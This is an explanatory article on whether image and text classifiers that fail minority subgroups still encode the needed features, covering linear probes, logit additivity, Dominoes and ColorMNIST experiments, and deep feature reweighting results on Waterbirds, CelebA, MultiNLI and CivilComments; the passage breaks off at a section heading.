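# Whether models with poor subgroup accuracy still encode the information needed to classify those subgroups

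## What does it mean for a model to fail a subgroup but encode the right information?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or written comments, into a fixed set of classes. Developers usually report its accuracy as an average over a test set, which can hide poor accuracy on one kind of input. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images where the background usually matched the bird. The network averaged 97.3% accuracy on new images but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, where guessing gives 50%.

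A result like this could arise in at least two ways. The network may never have learned to recognize a waterbird without the water. Or it may have computed features that separate the birds on any background, but given the background too much weight in the last step, where it combines those features. The first problem calls for new features, and the second for new weights on the existing ones. Telling them apart requires some vocabulary and a way to measure what information the features contain.

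### Groups, features and the parts of a network

Researchers in this area divide a dataset into *groups*, usually by label (such as the kind of bird) and another attribute (such as the background). Each combination of values is one group, so two labels and two backgrounds give four groups. A *minority group* is rare in the training data. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest test accuracy among all the groups, whatever their size.

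*Standard training*, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), over the network parameters θ, where ℓ measures how far the prediction for input xᵢ is from its label yᵢ. The formula doesn't account for groups, so a group with 1% of the examples contributes only 1% of the terms, and parameters that classify it poorly can still have a very low average loss. The usual comparison is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss of the group with the highest average loss.

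The attribute matters because it is correlated with the label in training. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, call a feature *spurious* if it predicts the label without being causally related to it. The background is spurious, while the bird is a *core* feature, one that determines the label. Which feature is spurious depends on the task. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, also trained models to predict the background instead of the bird, which made the bird the spurious feature.

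A deep classifier has two parts. The *feature extractor*, a long stack of layers, turns the input into a vector of numbers called the *representation*. The *last layer*, or head, can only take weighted sums of those numbers, one for each class, which serve as the class scores. In ResNet-50, the image network used for many of the results on birds and faces, the representation has 2,048 numbers.

### The four standard benchmarks

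Four datasets carry much of the evidence.

| Benchmark | Label to predict | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land (1%) |
| CelebA hair colour | Blond or not | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men (1%) |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction, entailment or neutral | Negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation (1%) |
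| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mention of an identity | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments with no mention (5%) |

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto landscapes from another. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, which gave 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. For validation and testing, they split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, because the small groups would otherwise have had too few images to measure accuracy.

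The correlations in the other three datasets are unintentional. CelebA consists of celebrity photographs, and 94% of the people labeled "blond" are women. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Crowd workers used words such as "never" or "nothing" in many of the contradictions, so those words predict contradiction. CivilComments consists of online comments, and its attribute is whether a comment mentions any of eight categories of gender, sexuality, race or religion.

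The correlations differ greatly in strength, based on percentages calculated from the group counts that Izmailov and colleagues list. In Waterbirds, 85% of the training images with a water background show a waterbird, compared with under 2% of those with a land background. In MultiNLI, 76% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest. In CivilComments, 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the others, so a classifier that used only the mention would be most accurate if it labeled every comment non-toxic. The mention can influence a prediction, but it cannot replace the content of a comment the way a background can replace the bird.

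Standard training does poorly on the worst group in all four datasets. Sagawa and colleagues measured 94.8% average accuracy but 41.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, and 82.5% against 65.7% on MultiNLI. Izmailov and colleagues measured 61.0% worst-group accuracy on CivilComments.

The benchmarks also have faults. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that some Waterbirds labels are wrong and that two versions of CivilComments are in use. One version merges the identity categories into a single attribute (the version in the table) and the other keeps them separate, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. The datasets also rank methods differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found only a mild correlation between results on Waterbirds and on CelebA, and the best method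 on Waterbirds came second to last on another benchmark, NICO++.

### A toy case

Suppose a representation has two entries, c for the core feature and s for the spurious one, each equal to +1 or −1. The label equals c. The head computes the score c + 2s and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative.

In the majority groups, c and s agree, so the score is +3 or −3 and the prediction is right. In the minority group with c = +1 and s = −1, the score is 1 − 2 = −1, so the head wrongly predicts −1. In the other minority group, with c = −1 and s = +1, the score is +1, so the head wrongly predicts +1. If c and s agree in 95% of the data, average accuracy is 95% and worst-group accuracy is zero.

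If the features stay the same and the weights change from (1, 2) to (1, 0), the score becomes c, the minority example scores +1, and accuracy is 100% in every group. The head can also reach 100% accuracy with a positive weight on the spurious entry s, as long as the weight on c is larger. With 3c + 2s, for instance, the minority example still scores +1.

The toy doesn't explain why training would produce the weights (1, 2), since its features are clean enough that (1, 0) already fits every training example. Real features are noisy and numerous. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) studies a more realistic model, with one core coordinate, one spurious coordinate and many coordinates of pure noise. The spurious coordinate matches the label in 90% of the training examples and has five times the scale of the core one.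 With enough noise coordinates, standard training puts much of the weight on the spurious coordinate and uses the noise to fit the remaining minority examples. The resulting classifier is right about the minority examples it was trained on and wrong about new ones, whereas the toy head is wrong about both. The bird network behaved more like the noisy model, since Sagawa and colleagues report 100% training accuracy even on its worst group.

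### Present, decodable, used

"The representation encodes the bird" can mean several things. The least demanding is that the information is *present*, meaning that some function, however complicated, could recover the label from the representation. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, explain why this is a weak requirement. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so it can lose information about the label but never add any, and no representation can contain more of it than the raw pixels. They compare a picture of a lion with a hex dump, a page of code that contains even more information than the picture, but only the picture would let a person recognize the danger in time.

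Most experiments test whether the information is *linearly decodable*. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier fitted to the network's frozen features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes the general form as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the vector of features, W and b are the probe's learned parameters, and g turns the scores into a prediction. Fitting the probe does not change the network. Alain and Bengio attached probes at successive depths of a ResNet-50 trained to classify photographs, and the probes' error on validation images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. The later layers cannot contain more information about the label than the input does, so the error fell because that information became easier to extract with a weighted sum.

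Suppose the representation in the toy case holds s and the product p = c × s instead of c. Multiplying s by p gives exactly c, so the information is present. But c is +1 when s and p are equal and −1 when they differ, and no straight line through the plane of s and p separates those cases. Every linear probe therefore gets at least one of the four groups wrong. So a failed linear probe does not show that information is absent, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) also cautions.

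Lee and colleagues also argue that a claim about linear decodability is neither true nor false until the model, layer, feature and data are specified. One of their examples is a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes distinguished black stones from white ones with 62–75% accuracy, which looked like a failure of linear decoding, but probes that distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" reached 99%.

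Encoding information is different from using it. A model *uses* the information if altering it inside the network changes the output to match, so testing for use requires an intervention. In image networks that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found positions in the final layer where a probe could read the count but which no longer affected the prediction. It also found positions in middle layers that affected the prediction, although a probe could read little there. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found a similar mismatch between decodability and use for demographic identity in a language model.

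Whether a model uses a feature also depends on whether one looks at its score or its predicted class. In the toy case with the score c + 2s, flipping the core feature c from +1 to −1 lowers the score by 2 but never changes the predicted class, because 2s always outweighs c. A network that fails a minority group may therefore give the core feature some weight, but too little to determine the predicted class for that group.

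For subgroup failures, the decodable sense is the useful one, because a probe for the label, placed on the representation just before the last layer, takes a weighted sum of the same features as the head. If the probe correctly classifies new images of waterbirds on land and the head does not, then better weights existed for the features the network already had. However, a probe trained on data with the original correlation can fail in the same way as the head, which is the problem Holstege and colleagues set out to fix. Researchers therefore often fit the probe on held-out data with equal numbers from every group. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) does this too, and keeps the fitted probe as the network's new last layer.

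### Two shortfalls

With a probe in hand, the distance between a model's worst-group accuracy and the best that anyone could hope for splits into two parts:

- **Weighting shortfall** = the probe's worst-group accuracy minus the model's own.
- **Representation shortfall** = the best attainable worst-group accuracy minus the probe's.

In the first version of the toy case, the model scores 0%, the probe scores 100% and the best attainable score is 100%, so the whole loss is a weighting shortfall. In the version with s and p, the best linear probe still scores 0% on its worst group, so the whole loss is a representation shortfall, even though the representation contains all the information needed. A large representation shortfall therefore means that a linear readout could not recover the information, which the network may still encode.

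Both figures need careful interpretation because worst-group accuracy is the accuracy of whichever group does worst, and that group can change. Suppose new weights raise accuracy on waterbirds on land from 60% to 92% but lower accuracy on landbirds on water to 88%. The weighting shortfall is then 28 points, although accuracy on the group that was failing rose by 32. The shortfall can also be negative. On CivilComments, Izmailov and colleagues found that a network trained with group DRO and early stopping had a worst-group accuracy of 80.4% with its own head and 77.3% with a refitted one, a shortfall of −3.1 points.

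The best attainable accuracy is harder to determine because nobody observes it directly. Kirichenko and colleagues estimated it on synthetic images with a simple digit in the top half as the spurious feature and a harder picture in the bottom half as the core feature. They blacked out the top half, trained and tested a network on what remained, and used its accuracy as the upper bound. In ordinary photographs of faces, the two features can't be separated so cleanly. Waterbirds also contains wrong labels, so even a perfect bird classifier would disagree with some of them.

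The representation shortfall combines information that a linear probe cannot reach with information that the probe misses because it had too few examples to learn from. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) makes a related split for image encoders that learn without labels, but separates these two sources of error. Across 169 encoders, the shortage of examples had become the larger source in the best recent models. This shortage can change which encoder looks better. One encoder beat another by 76% to 74% when the probes had all the labelled images, but lost by 37% to 63% when they had three images per class. On Waterbirds, the smallest validation groups have 133 images each, so a probe set drawn equally from the four groups has at most 532 images to fit 2,048 weights. Dubois and colleagues add that the numbers from this kind of split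 depend on the order in which one lifts the limitations.

The two shortfalls locate a loss of accuracy on one side or the other of the last layer, but they don't explain its cause. *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a classifier is right 95% of the time but keeps failing one small subgroup, even after retraining. The subgroup's labels may be noisier than the rest, its inputs may differ from anything in the training data, or the representation may have merged distinctions that the subgroup needs. Any of these could leave a probe with low accuracy. To tell them apart, the paper proposes checking the labels independently, measuring the missing context, and comparing the current representation with a richer one on the same held-out subgroup. If the errors persist with verified labels and known context, and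 disappear only with the richer representation, there is much stronger evidence that the representation is the cause.

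## What showed that failing networks still learn the features a subgroup needs?

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found on two image datasets that overparameterization, or giving a model far more parameters than it has training examples, hurts worst-group accuracy but not average accuracy. Large models did well on the worst group if the researchers first discarded some of the majority groups' training examples, so developers seemed to have to choose between using a large model and using all of their data. In *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation* (2021), Menon, Rawat and Kumar argued that in certain settings poor worst-group accuracy comes only from the last layer, which developers can correct after training.

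### Clusters and shifted scores

Menon and colleagues took networks trained in the standard way and mapped their representations with t-SNE, a method that places vectors on a flat page so that similar ones lie close together. The subgroups clustered reasonably well. This evidence is only suggestive, because t-SNE can distort distances and doesn't show whether a weighted sum of the features could separate the labels. Their first repair, *classifier retraining*, was a more direct check. They froze the features and fitted a new last layer, for example on data from which they had removed part of the dominant subgroups.

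Their second piece of evidence came from the logits, the class scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. The logits of different subgroups had similar distributions, but with a consistent shift between them. The toy score c + 2s behaves this way. When s = +1, the two classes score +3 and +1, and when s = −1, they score −1 and −3. The positive class always scores higher within each value of s, but a cutoff at zero puts both classes on the same side.

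The second repair therefore changes only the cutoff, not the features or weights. It predicts the positive class when the score exceeds t(a) rather than zero. The developer uses validation data to choose this threshold for each value of the attribute a. In the toy case, thresholds of 2 for s = +1 and −2 for s = −1 classify every example correctly. But this repair requires knowing the attribute of each new input, such as whether a bird is standing on land, whereas classifier retraining needs group information only while fitting the new layer.

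Both repairs were competitive with methods that alter training. After correction, larger models could also do better on the worst subgroup, the opposite of what work in 2020 had seemed to show. The larger networks had features good enough to classify the rare groups, but the uncorrected decision rule had hidden this. A later paper, *How Does Overparametrization Affect Performance on Minority Groups?*, cites experiments in which overparameterized models did better on minority groups after standard training, without correction.

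### Removing the background

Repairing the last layer shows that the features were usable, but it also introduces new weights. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the original weights instead. They built versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images, dropping both minority groups for the 100% version. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version and tested it on the same birds against plain grey. For comparison, they also trained a network on the grey images alone.

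| Training images | Worst group, original test images | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.6% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained at 100% correlation classified only 38.4% of its worst group correctly, which is worse than guessing, so its predictions matched the background on most of those images. On grey backgrounds, it was nearly as accurate as the network trained on balanced data. Its last layer must therefore have given the bird enough weight to decide the prediction when no conflicting background was present.

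The two columns are not quite comparable. Removing the backgrounds leaves only two groups, one for each kind of bird, and the lowest of two accuracies tends to be higher than the lowest of four. But this cannot explain a rise from 38.4% to 94.6%, because average accuracy also rose, from 71.5% to 95%.

The network in the last row trained only on images with grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned to associate water with waterbirds. Yet it scored 75.2% on its worst group of original images (first column), about the same as the network trained at 95% correlation. Unfamiliar backgrounds can apparently lower worst-group accuracy as much as a learned shortcut does, so we can't tell from low worst-group accuracy alone which of the two happened.

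The results were similar on the reversed task, where the networks had to predict the background. At 95% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on the original images and 93.1% on images with the birds removed. At 100% correlation, it was 36.1% and 92.7%. So the networks used whichever feature was correlated with the label. Their failures on Waterbirds did not come from a general preference for backgrounds, which researchers had often suggested as the cause.

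All of these networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may have had useful bird features before they processed any Waterbirds images. The test shows that the features were there at the end of training, whatever their origin. *Representation Invariance and Allocation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) points to a stronger kind of result, in which leaving a whole subgroup out of training did not affect performance on that subgroup. On Waterbirds, leaving out the minority groups made the predictions much worse but barely reduced the accuracy on grey.

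### Why removal works so well on birds

To look for an explanation, Kirichenko and colleagues computed the network's logit for each full test image, for the bird on a grey background, and for the background without the bird. The sum of the last two logits closely approximated the first, a pattern they call *logit additivity*.

Suppose that a waterbird on a grey background gets a logit of +2, where positive means "waterbird", and that an empty forest gets −3. The picture of that bird in that forest then gets about −1, and the network classifies it as a landbird, even though the bird contributes the same +2 in both pictures. The bird's logit correlated more strongly with the full picture's logit than the background's did, so the network gave the bird substantial weight but failed when the background outweighed it.

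Additivity would also account for the shift that Menon and colleagues found. If a land background lowers every score by roughly the same amount, the birds on land keep their order, and a lower threshold for land images corrects for the shift. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar pattern from a simplified model of training, in which the spurious attribute shifts an example's loss up or down regardless of how strong its core features are. The direct evidence for additivity is limited to scatter plots for a network trained on Waterbirds, where the birds and backgrounds are separate images pasted together.

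### Hair without faces

Ordinary photographs are harder to separate into parts, but Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) tried this on CelebA's hair-colour task in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*. They used segmentation masks to cut the hair out of 29,300 photographs and placed it on a grey background. They then took a ResNet-18 trained in the standard way, refitted its last layer on 428 of the hair images (107 from each group) and tested it on the other 28,872.

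With its own last layer, the network had averaged 94.6% accuracy on the original test photographs but only 26.8% on the worst group. With the refitted layer, it averaged 87.8% on the hair images and 86.3% on the worst group. A second network, trained on a balanced sample of CelebA, reached 82.7% on the worst group of hair images. The features learned from the unbalanced data were at least as good for this task, possibly because a balanced sample leaves out most of the photographs. The smallest group is blond men, and four groups of that size total only 5,548 images.

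The result agrees with the one on birds but is weaker evidence. Mao and colleagues changed the images and the last layer at the same time, so the rise from 26.8% to 86.3% could come from either change. The hair also came from the network's own training photographs, which may have raised the scores. And a cut-out of hair still shows its length and style, so some signs of gender remain.

### When the spurious feature is much simpler

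Birds and backgrounds seem to be about equally easy for a network to learn. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) had studied features that differ more in difficulty, and their conclusion seemed to rule out that failing networks learn the core feature. They stacked a handwritten digit from MNIST on top of a small photograph from CIFAR-10. The image was always a zero above a car in one class and a one above a truck in the other. Either half is enough to predict the label, but the digits are much easier to tell apart.

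To find out which half of the image a trained network used, Shah and colleagues replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly drawn image. The replacement still looks normal but carries no information about the label. Randomizing the digits left the network's scores unrelated to the label, while randomizing the photographs hardly changed the scores. This held for four architectures. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4%, so they weren't too hard to learn.

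Shah and colleagues concluded that simplicity bias can be extreme, with networks relying only on the simplest feature. They supported this with synthetic data, where they could define a feature's simplicity exactly, as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature. They proved that training a small network with one hidden layer puts nearly all the weight on a feature that needs one straight cut and leaves the weights on a feature that needs more than one close to their random starting values. In another experiment, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. The networks still used only the simple feature, and their test accuracy stayed at about 95%.

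However, the image experiments measured only outputs. If the score doesn't change with the photograph, the representation may have no information about cars and trucks, or it may have that information but the last layer gives it no weight.

### Decoding the harder half

Kirichenko and colleagues returned to these stacked images, known as *Dominoes*, to separate the two explanations. They kept the zeros and ones on top and placed below them either sevens and nines, coats and dresses from Fashion-MNIST, or the cars and trucks. The lower half always determined the label, while the digit on top agreed with it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. They trained a ResNet-20 on each version without pretraining, then fitted a linear probe to its features using held-out images with all four combinations of top and bottom in equal numbers.

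At 95% and 99% correlation, the probe classified the lower half with high accuracy in all three datasets, almost matching a network trained and tested on the lower half alone. The networks' own predictions also depended to some extent on the lower half. A few counterexamples in the training data were therefore enough to prevent the complete reliance that Shah and colleagues reported under perfect correlation.

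At 100% correlation, the networks' own worst-group accuracy was 0% in all three datasets. The probes reached 99% on sevens and nines and also did well on coats and dresses, but they did much worse on cars and trucks.

As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on the top digit alone, with no training signal about the lower half, and then fitted probes for the lower half to those networks' features. The probes reached 92.5% on sevens and nines, 92.1% on coats and dresses and 61.4% on cars and trucks. Features learned for telling zeros from ones are evidently good enough to tell coats from dresses as well.

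At 100% correlation, only the probe on sevens and nines clearly beat this control, scoring 99% against 92.5%. The other two datasets gave about the same results as the control, so the high score on coats and dresses is no evidence that the network learned anything about clothes from the stacked images. On cars and trucks, the probe scored little more than the 61.4% that digit features give, compared with 50% for guessing. Shah and colleagues were therefore close to right about that dataset, even at the level of the representation. At 95% and 99% correlation, the probes beat the control on every dataset, so those networks had learned features of the lower half itself.

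Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, found a similar limit in a version with all ten digits and all ten kinds of photograph. They trained a ResNet-18 on images in which the digit and the kind of photograph were perfectly correlated. At many points during training, they fitted probes to its features using randomly paired images. The probes for the photograph peaked at about 45% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing and about 90% for a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The probes for the digit reached about 99%.

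The photograph also became harder to read from the representation as training went on. Between epochs 64 and 256 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the probe, which had a mild penalty on large weights, lost about 8 points of accuracy. A probe without the penalty lost no accuracy, but its weights grew much larger. The information was still there, but its signal had become so weak relative to the rest of the representation that a probe needed large weights to detect it. When the digits matched the photographs in 95% of the training images instead of all of them, the probe no longer lost accuracy late in training.

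Noise, as well as correlation, affects which features a network learns. *Freeze then Train* (2022) added noise to the two halves of Dominoes images and found that how much standard training helped decoding depended on the noise levels. According to its theory, standard training learns the core feature only if that feature is much less noisy than the spurious one.

### A gradual version with coloured digits

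The Dominoes experiments used only three strengths of correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a wider range with *ColorMNIST*, a set of coloured digits in five classes (zero or one, two or three, and so on). Each class has its own colour, and the strength of the correlation is the share of the class's training digits that have that colour. They trained a small convolutional network at each strength and then refitted its last layer on digits with random colours.

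A network trained with no correlation reached 94.5% on its worst group. If we take that as the best attainable accuracy, the results split into the two shortfalls as follows, in percentage points:

| Digits with their class's colour | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, refitted last layer | Weighting shortfall | Representation shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% | 8.7 | 0.7 |
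| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% | 26.6 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% | 50.8 | 2.9 |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 80.4 | 14.1 |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% | 77.3 | 17.2 |

Up to 95%, nearly all of the lost accuracy comes from how the network weights its features. The network's own accuracy on the worst group falls by more than half, while the refitted layer loses only about 3 points. The features get noticeably worse between 95% and 99.5%, but even at 100% the weighting accounts for most of the loss. Some of that 77.3% may have the same explanation as the coats and dresses, since a network could develop features that pick up a digit's shape without needing them to predict the label.

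### What removal and decoding can each miss

Removing the background changes only the input, while decoding changes only the last layer. The two tests often agree, but either can succeed where the other fails.

Removing the spurious feature from an image can fail to reveal a core feature that the network has learned. If the last layer gives the core feature no weight, the output has nothing left to depend on, and accuracy stays low however good the representation is. Whatever replaces the spurious feature can also affect the prediction. In one test, Kirichenko and colleagues blacked out the top half of their Dominoes images. They note that a black square has few white pixels, so it looks more like a one than a zero. A network could therefore keep predicting the class associated with "one" for every image. They added the probes for this reason.

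Removing the background can also make a representation look better than it is. A network might compute clear bird features on plain grey but much poorer ones when there are trees behind the bird. It would then be accurate on grey, but no choice of new weights would help with the actual photographs. Logit additivity makes this somewhat less of a concern on Waterbirds, because the bird seems to contribute about the same amount to the score with and without a background. This may not hold for images in which the two features overlap or interact.

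Decoding avoids this problem because it uses the original images, including the combinations on which the network fails. But a probe learns from its own labelled examples, so it can succeed by using features the network learned for another purpose, as it did with the coats and dresses. It can also fail when the information is faint, as in the late stages of Tsoy and Konstantinov's training runs, or when no weighted sum can extract it. A decoding result is therefore much more informative when compared with a control, such as the network trained on digits alone.

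Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, swapped one part of an image for another normal-looking one, as Shah and colleagues did, and measured the effect inside the network as well as at the output. They used Dominoes images, which combine digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, swapped each half in turn, and calculated the photograph's share of the total change. At the output, this share was 69.9% after standard training and 81.6% after they refitted the last layer on balanced data, compared with 95.6% for a network trained without the correlation. Refitting raised accuracy on the minority groups from 67.5% to 75.6%.

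Chew and Wang attribute the limited gain to entanglement, since many individual features changed when they swapped either half. One step earlier, the network has a grid for each feature, with one value per region of the image, and most positions in the grid responded to only one half. The network then averages each grid into a single number, which mixes information from the two halves. When Chew and Wang replaced the average with a learned weighting of the positions, minority accuracy reached 79.0%. A probe on the final representation can therefore underestimate the information available one step earlier.

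*Complexity Matters* (2024) seems to disagree with Chew and Wang, but the two papers measured different things. The experiments in *Complexity Matters* refitted the last layer to read either the core or the spurious feature, and they suggest that the two may be disentangled there from the start of training. Suppose a representation has the entries c + s and c − s. Each entry changes when either c or s changes, so both are entangled by Chew and Wang's measure. But a linear layer can easily add them to get 2c, which removes s. Mixed features limit a new last layer only if no weighted sum can undo the mixing. In Chew and Wang's experiment, the better evidence for that is the 3.4 points that the refitted layer failed to recover.

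## How much accuracy does retraining the last layer recover, and what data does it need?

Refitting the last layer began as a way to test what a network has learned, but it also produces a better classifier. Kirichenko and colleagues turned it into a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR) and tested it on the four standard benchmarks. Its performance depends heavily on the examples used for refitting, especially whether the network has already trained on them and how evenly they cover the groups.

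### Deep feature reweighting step by step

1. Train the whole network in the standard way on the full training set. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others. Run the held-out examples through the frozen layers once and store the representations.
3. Make a balanced set from the held-out examples by keeping all of the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from every other group.
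4. Rescale each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on this set. Then fit a logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its scores into probabilities, by minimizing (1/m) Σ ℓ(w; hᵢ, yᵢ) + λ Σ |wⱼ|. Here m is the number of examples, hᵢ is the representation of example i, yᵢ is its label and w holds the weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for ten random draws and average the ten sets of weights. The average is the new last layer.

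The second term in step 4 is an L1 penalty, which pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. It matters because the balanced sets are small, and on Waterbirds many different sets of weights could fit the 532 examples perfectly. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. The penalty's strength, λ, is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the layer on half of the validation data, picked the λ with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted the layer on all the validation data.

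Averaging makes up for some of the data that step 3 discards. CelebA's validation set has 19,867 photographs, but only 182 show blond men, so each balanced set has 728 photographs. Every draw contains the same 182 blond men and a different sample of everyone else. Averaging the weights of linear classifiers is the same as averaging their scores, which reduces the influence of any one sample. On CelebA, a single fit reached about 85% on the worst group, and an average of three fits reached 88.6%.

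### Results on the four benchmarks

The table compares DFR with standard training and with group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on the worst group. The mean accuracies weight each group by its share of the training data, so they show how accurate a model would be if the original correlation persisted.

| Benchmark | Worst group: standard | Worst group: DFR | Worst group: group DRO | Mean: standard | Mean: DFR | Mean: group DRO |
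|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 88.9% |

Retraining only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 41.4 points on CelebA, 18.0 on Waterbirds, 14.5 on CivilComments and 8.8 on MultiNLI. These gains are the accuracy the original networks lost because their last layers weighted the features poorly.

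DFR also lowered mean accuracy by 4 to 5 points on every benchmark except MultiNLI, where the loss was 0.7 points. On CelebA, blond men make up less than 1% of the data, so even a 41-point gain for them adds only about 0.4 points to the mean, and the other groups must have lost more than 4 points on average. Some loss is expected because the background or the person's gender helps predict the label while the correlation holds. A developer who expects future data to look like the training data would be better off with the original last layer.

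DFR and group DRO perform about equally well, except on MultiNLI, where group DRO is 3 points better. The 0.6-point gap on CelebA amounts to about one photograph, since the test set has only 180 blond men. DFR needs group labels only for the validation set, while group DRO also needs one for each of CelebA's 162,770 training photographs.

The comparison still favours DFR in one respect, because DFR fits weights to the validation data, while group DRO uses those data only to choose its settings. Kirichenko and colleagues also ran a version of DFR that takes its balanced set from the training data, so that both methods fit the same examples. This version had lower worst-group accuracy than group DRO on all four benchmarks, by 1.2 points on Waterbirds and by 6 to 12 points on the others.

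A network's worst-group accuracy before its last layer was retrained was a poor predictor of its worst-group accuracy afterward. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds with eight combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and data augmentation. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before retraining and from 88.0% to 93.1% after. The network with the lowest initial accuracy reached 88.0%, and the one with the highest reached 89.5%.

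Retraining more than the last layer did not help. Retraining the last two layers from scratch on the balanced validation data gave worst-group accuracy of 93.1% on Waterbirds and 87.2% on CelebA. Retraining the last block of layers gave 90.7% and 83.0%, and retraining the whole network gave 35.6% and 77.8%. A few hundred examples are too few to train millions of parameters, so these results don't rule out gains from changing the earlier layers. Chew and Wang gained accuracy by changing the averaging step just before the last layer.

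### Texture and backgrounds in ImageNet

The benchmarks are small tasks that researchers chose for their spurious correlations. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried DFR on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs. Networks like this tend to classify objects by texture, whereas people usually use shape. The standard test for this tendency uses images in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of one animal filled with the skin of another. A network's *shape bias* is the share of these images that it classifies by shape.

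Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on Stylized ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet with the original textures replaced. They compared the result with networks in which every layer had been trained on such images.

| Images used to train the feature extractor | Images used to train the last layer | Shape bias | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 21.4% | 76.0% |
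| Ordinary | Stylized | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Ordinary | Both | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Both | Both | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Stylized | Stylized | 81.4% | 60.3% |

Retraining the last layer on stylized images raised the shape bias by 12.6 points, about a fifth of the 60-point difference between the ordinary network and one trained only on stylized images. The new layer was trained on 1.2 million images, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the remaining difference. The features learned from ordinary photographs seem to contain some shape information that the original last layer underuses, but much less than a network can learn when texture isn't useful for classification. When both ordinary and stylized images were used for training, retraining only the last layer gave a shape bias of 30.6%, close to the 34.7% from training the whole network.

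Another network was trained on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones. Its shape bias was 20.5%, slightly below the standard network's, yet it was more accurate on ordinary, corrupted and artistic images. Earlier work had also found that its features transferred better to another task. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that it had learned better shape features but that its last layer gave more weight to texture. A network with low shape bias can therefore still have good shape features, just as one with low worst-group accuracy can still have good bird features.

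To test the effect of backgrounds, the researchers used ImageNet-9, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and includes versions with altered backgrounds. A last layer fitted to 45,000 ordinary images classified 92% of objects correctly on a black background but only 86% on a randomly chosen one. Refitting the layer on images with random backgrounds reduced how often a change of background changed the prediction, from 12.5% to 7.6%. Using an equal mix of random and original backgrounds reduced the rate to 6.9% and left accuracy on ordinary images nearly unchanged. Refitting brought little improvement on a test set of artistic renditions, which differ from ordinary photographs mainly in ways other than their backgrounds.

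### Why the examples must be new to the network

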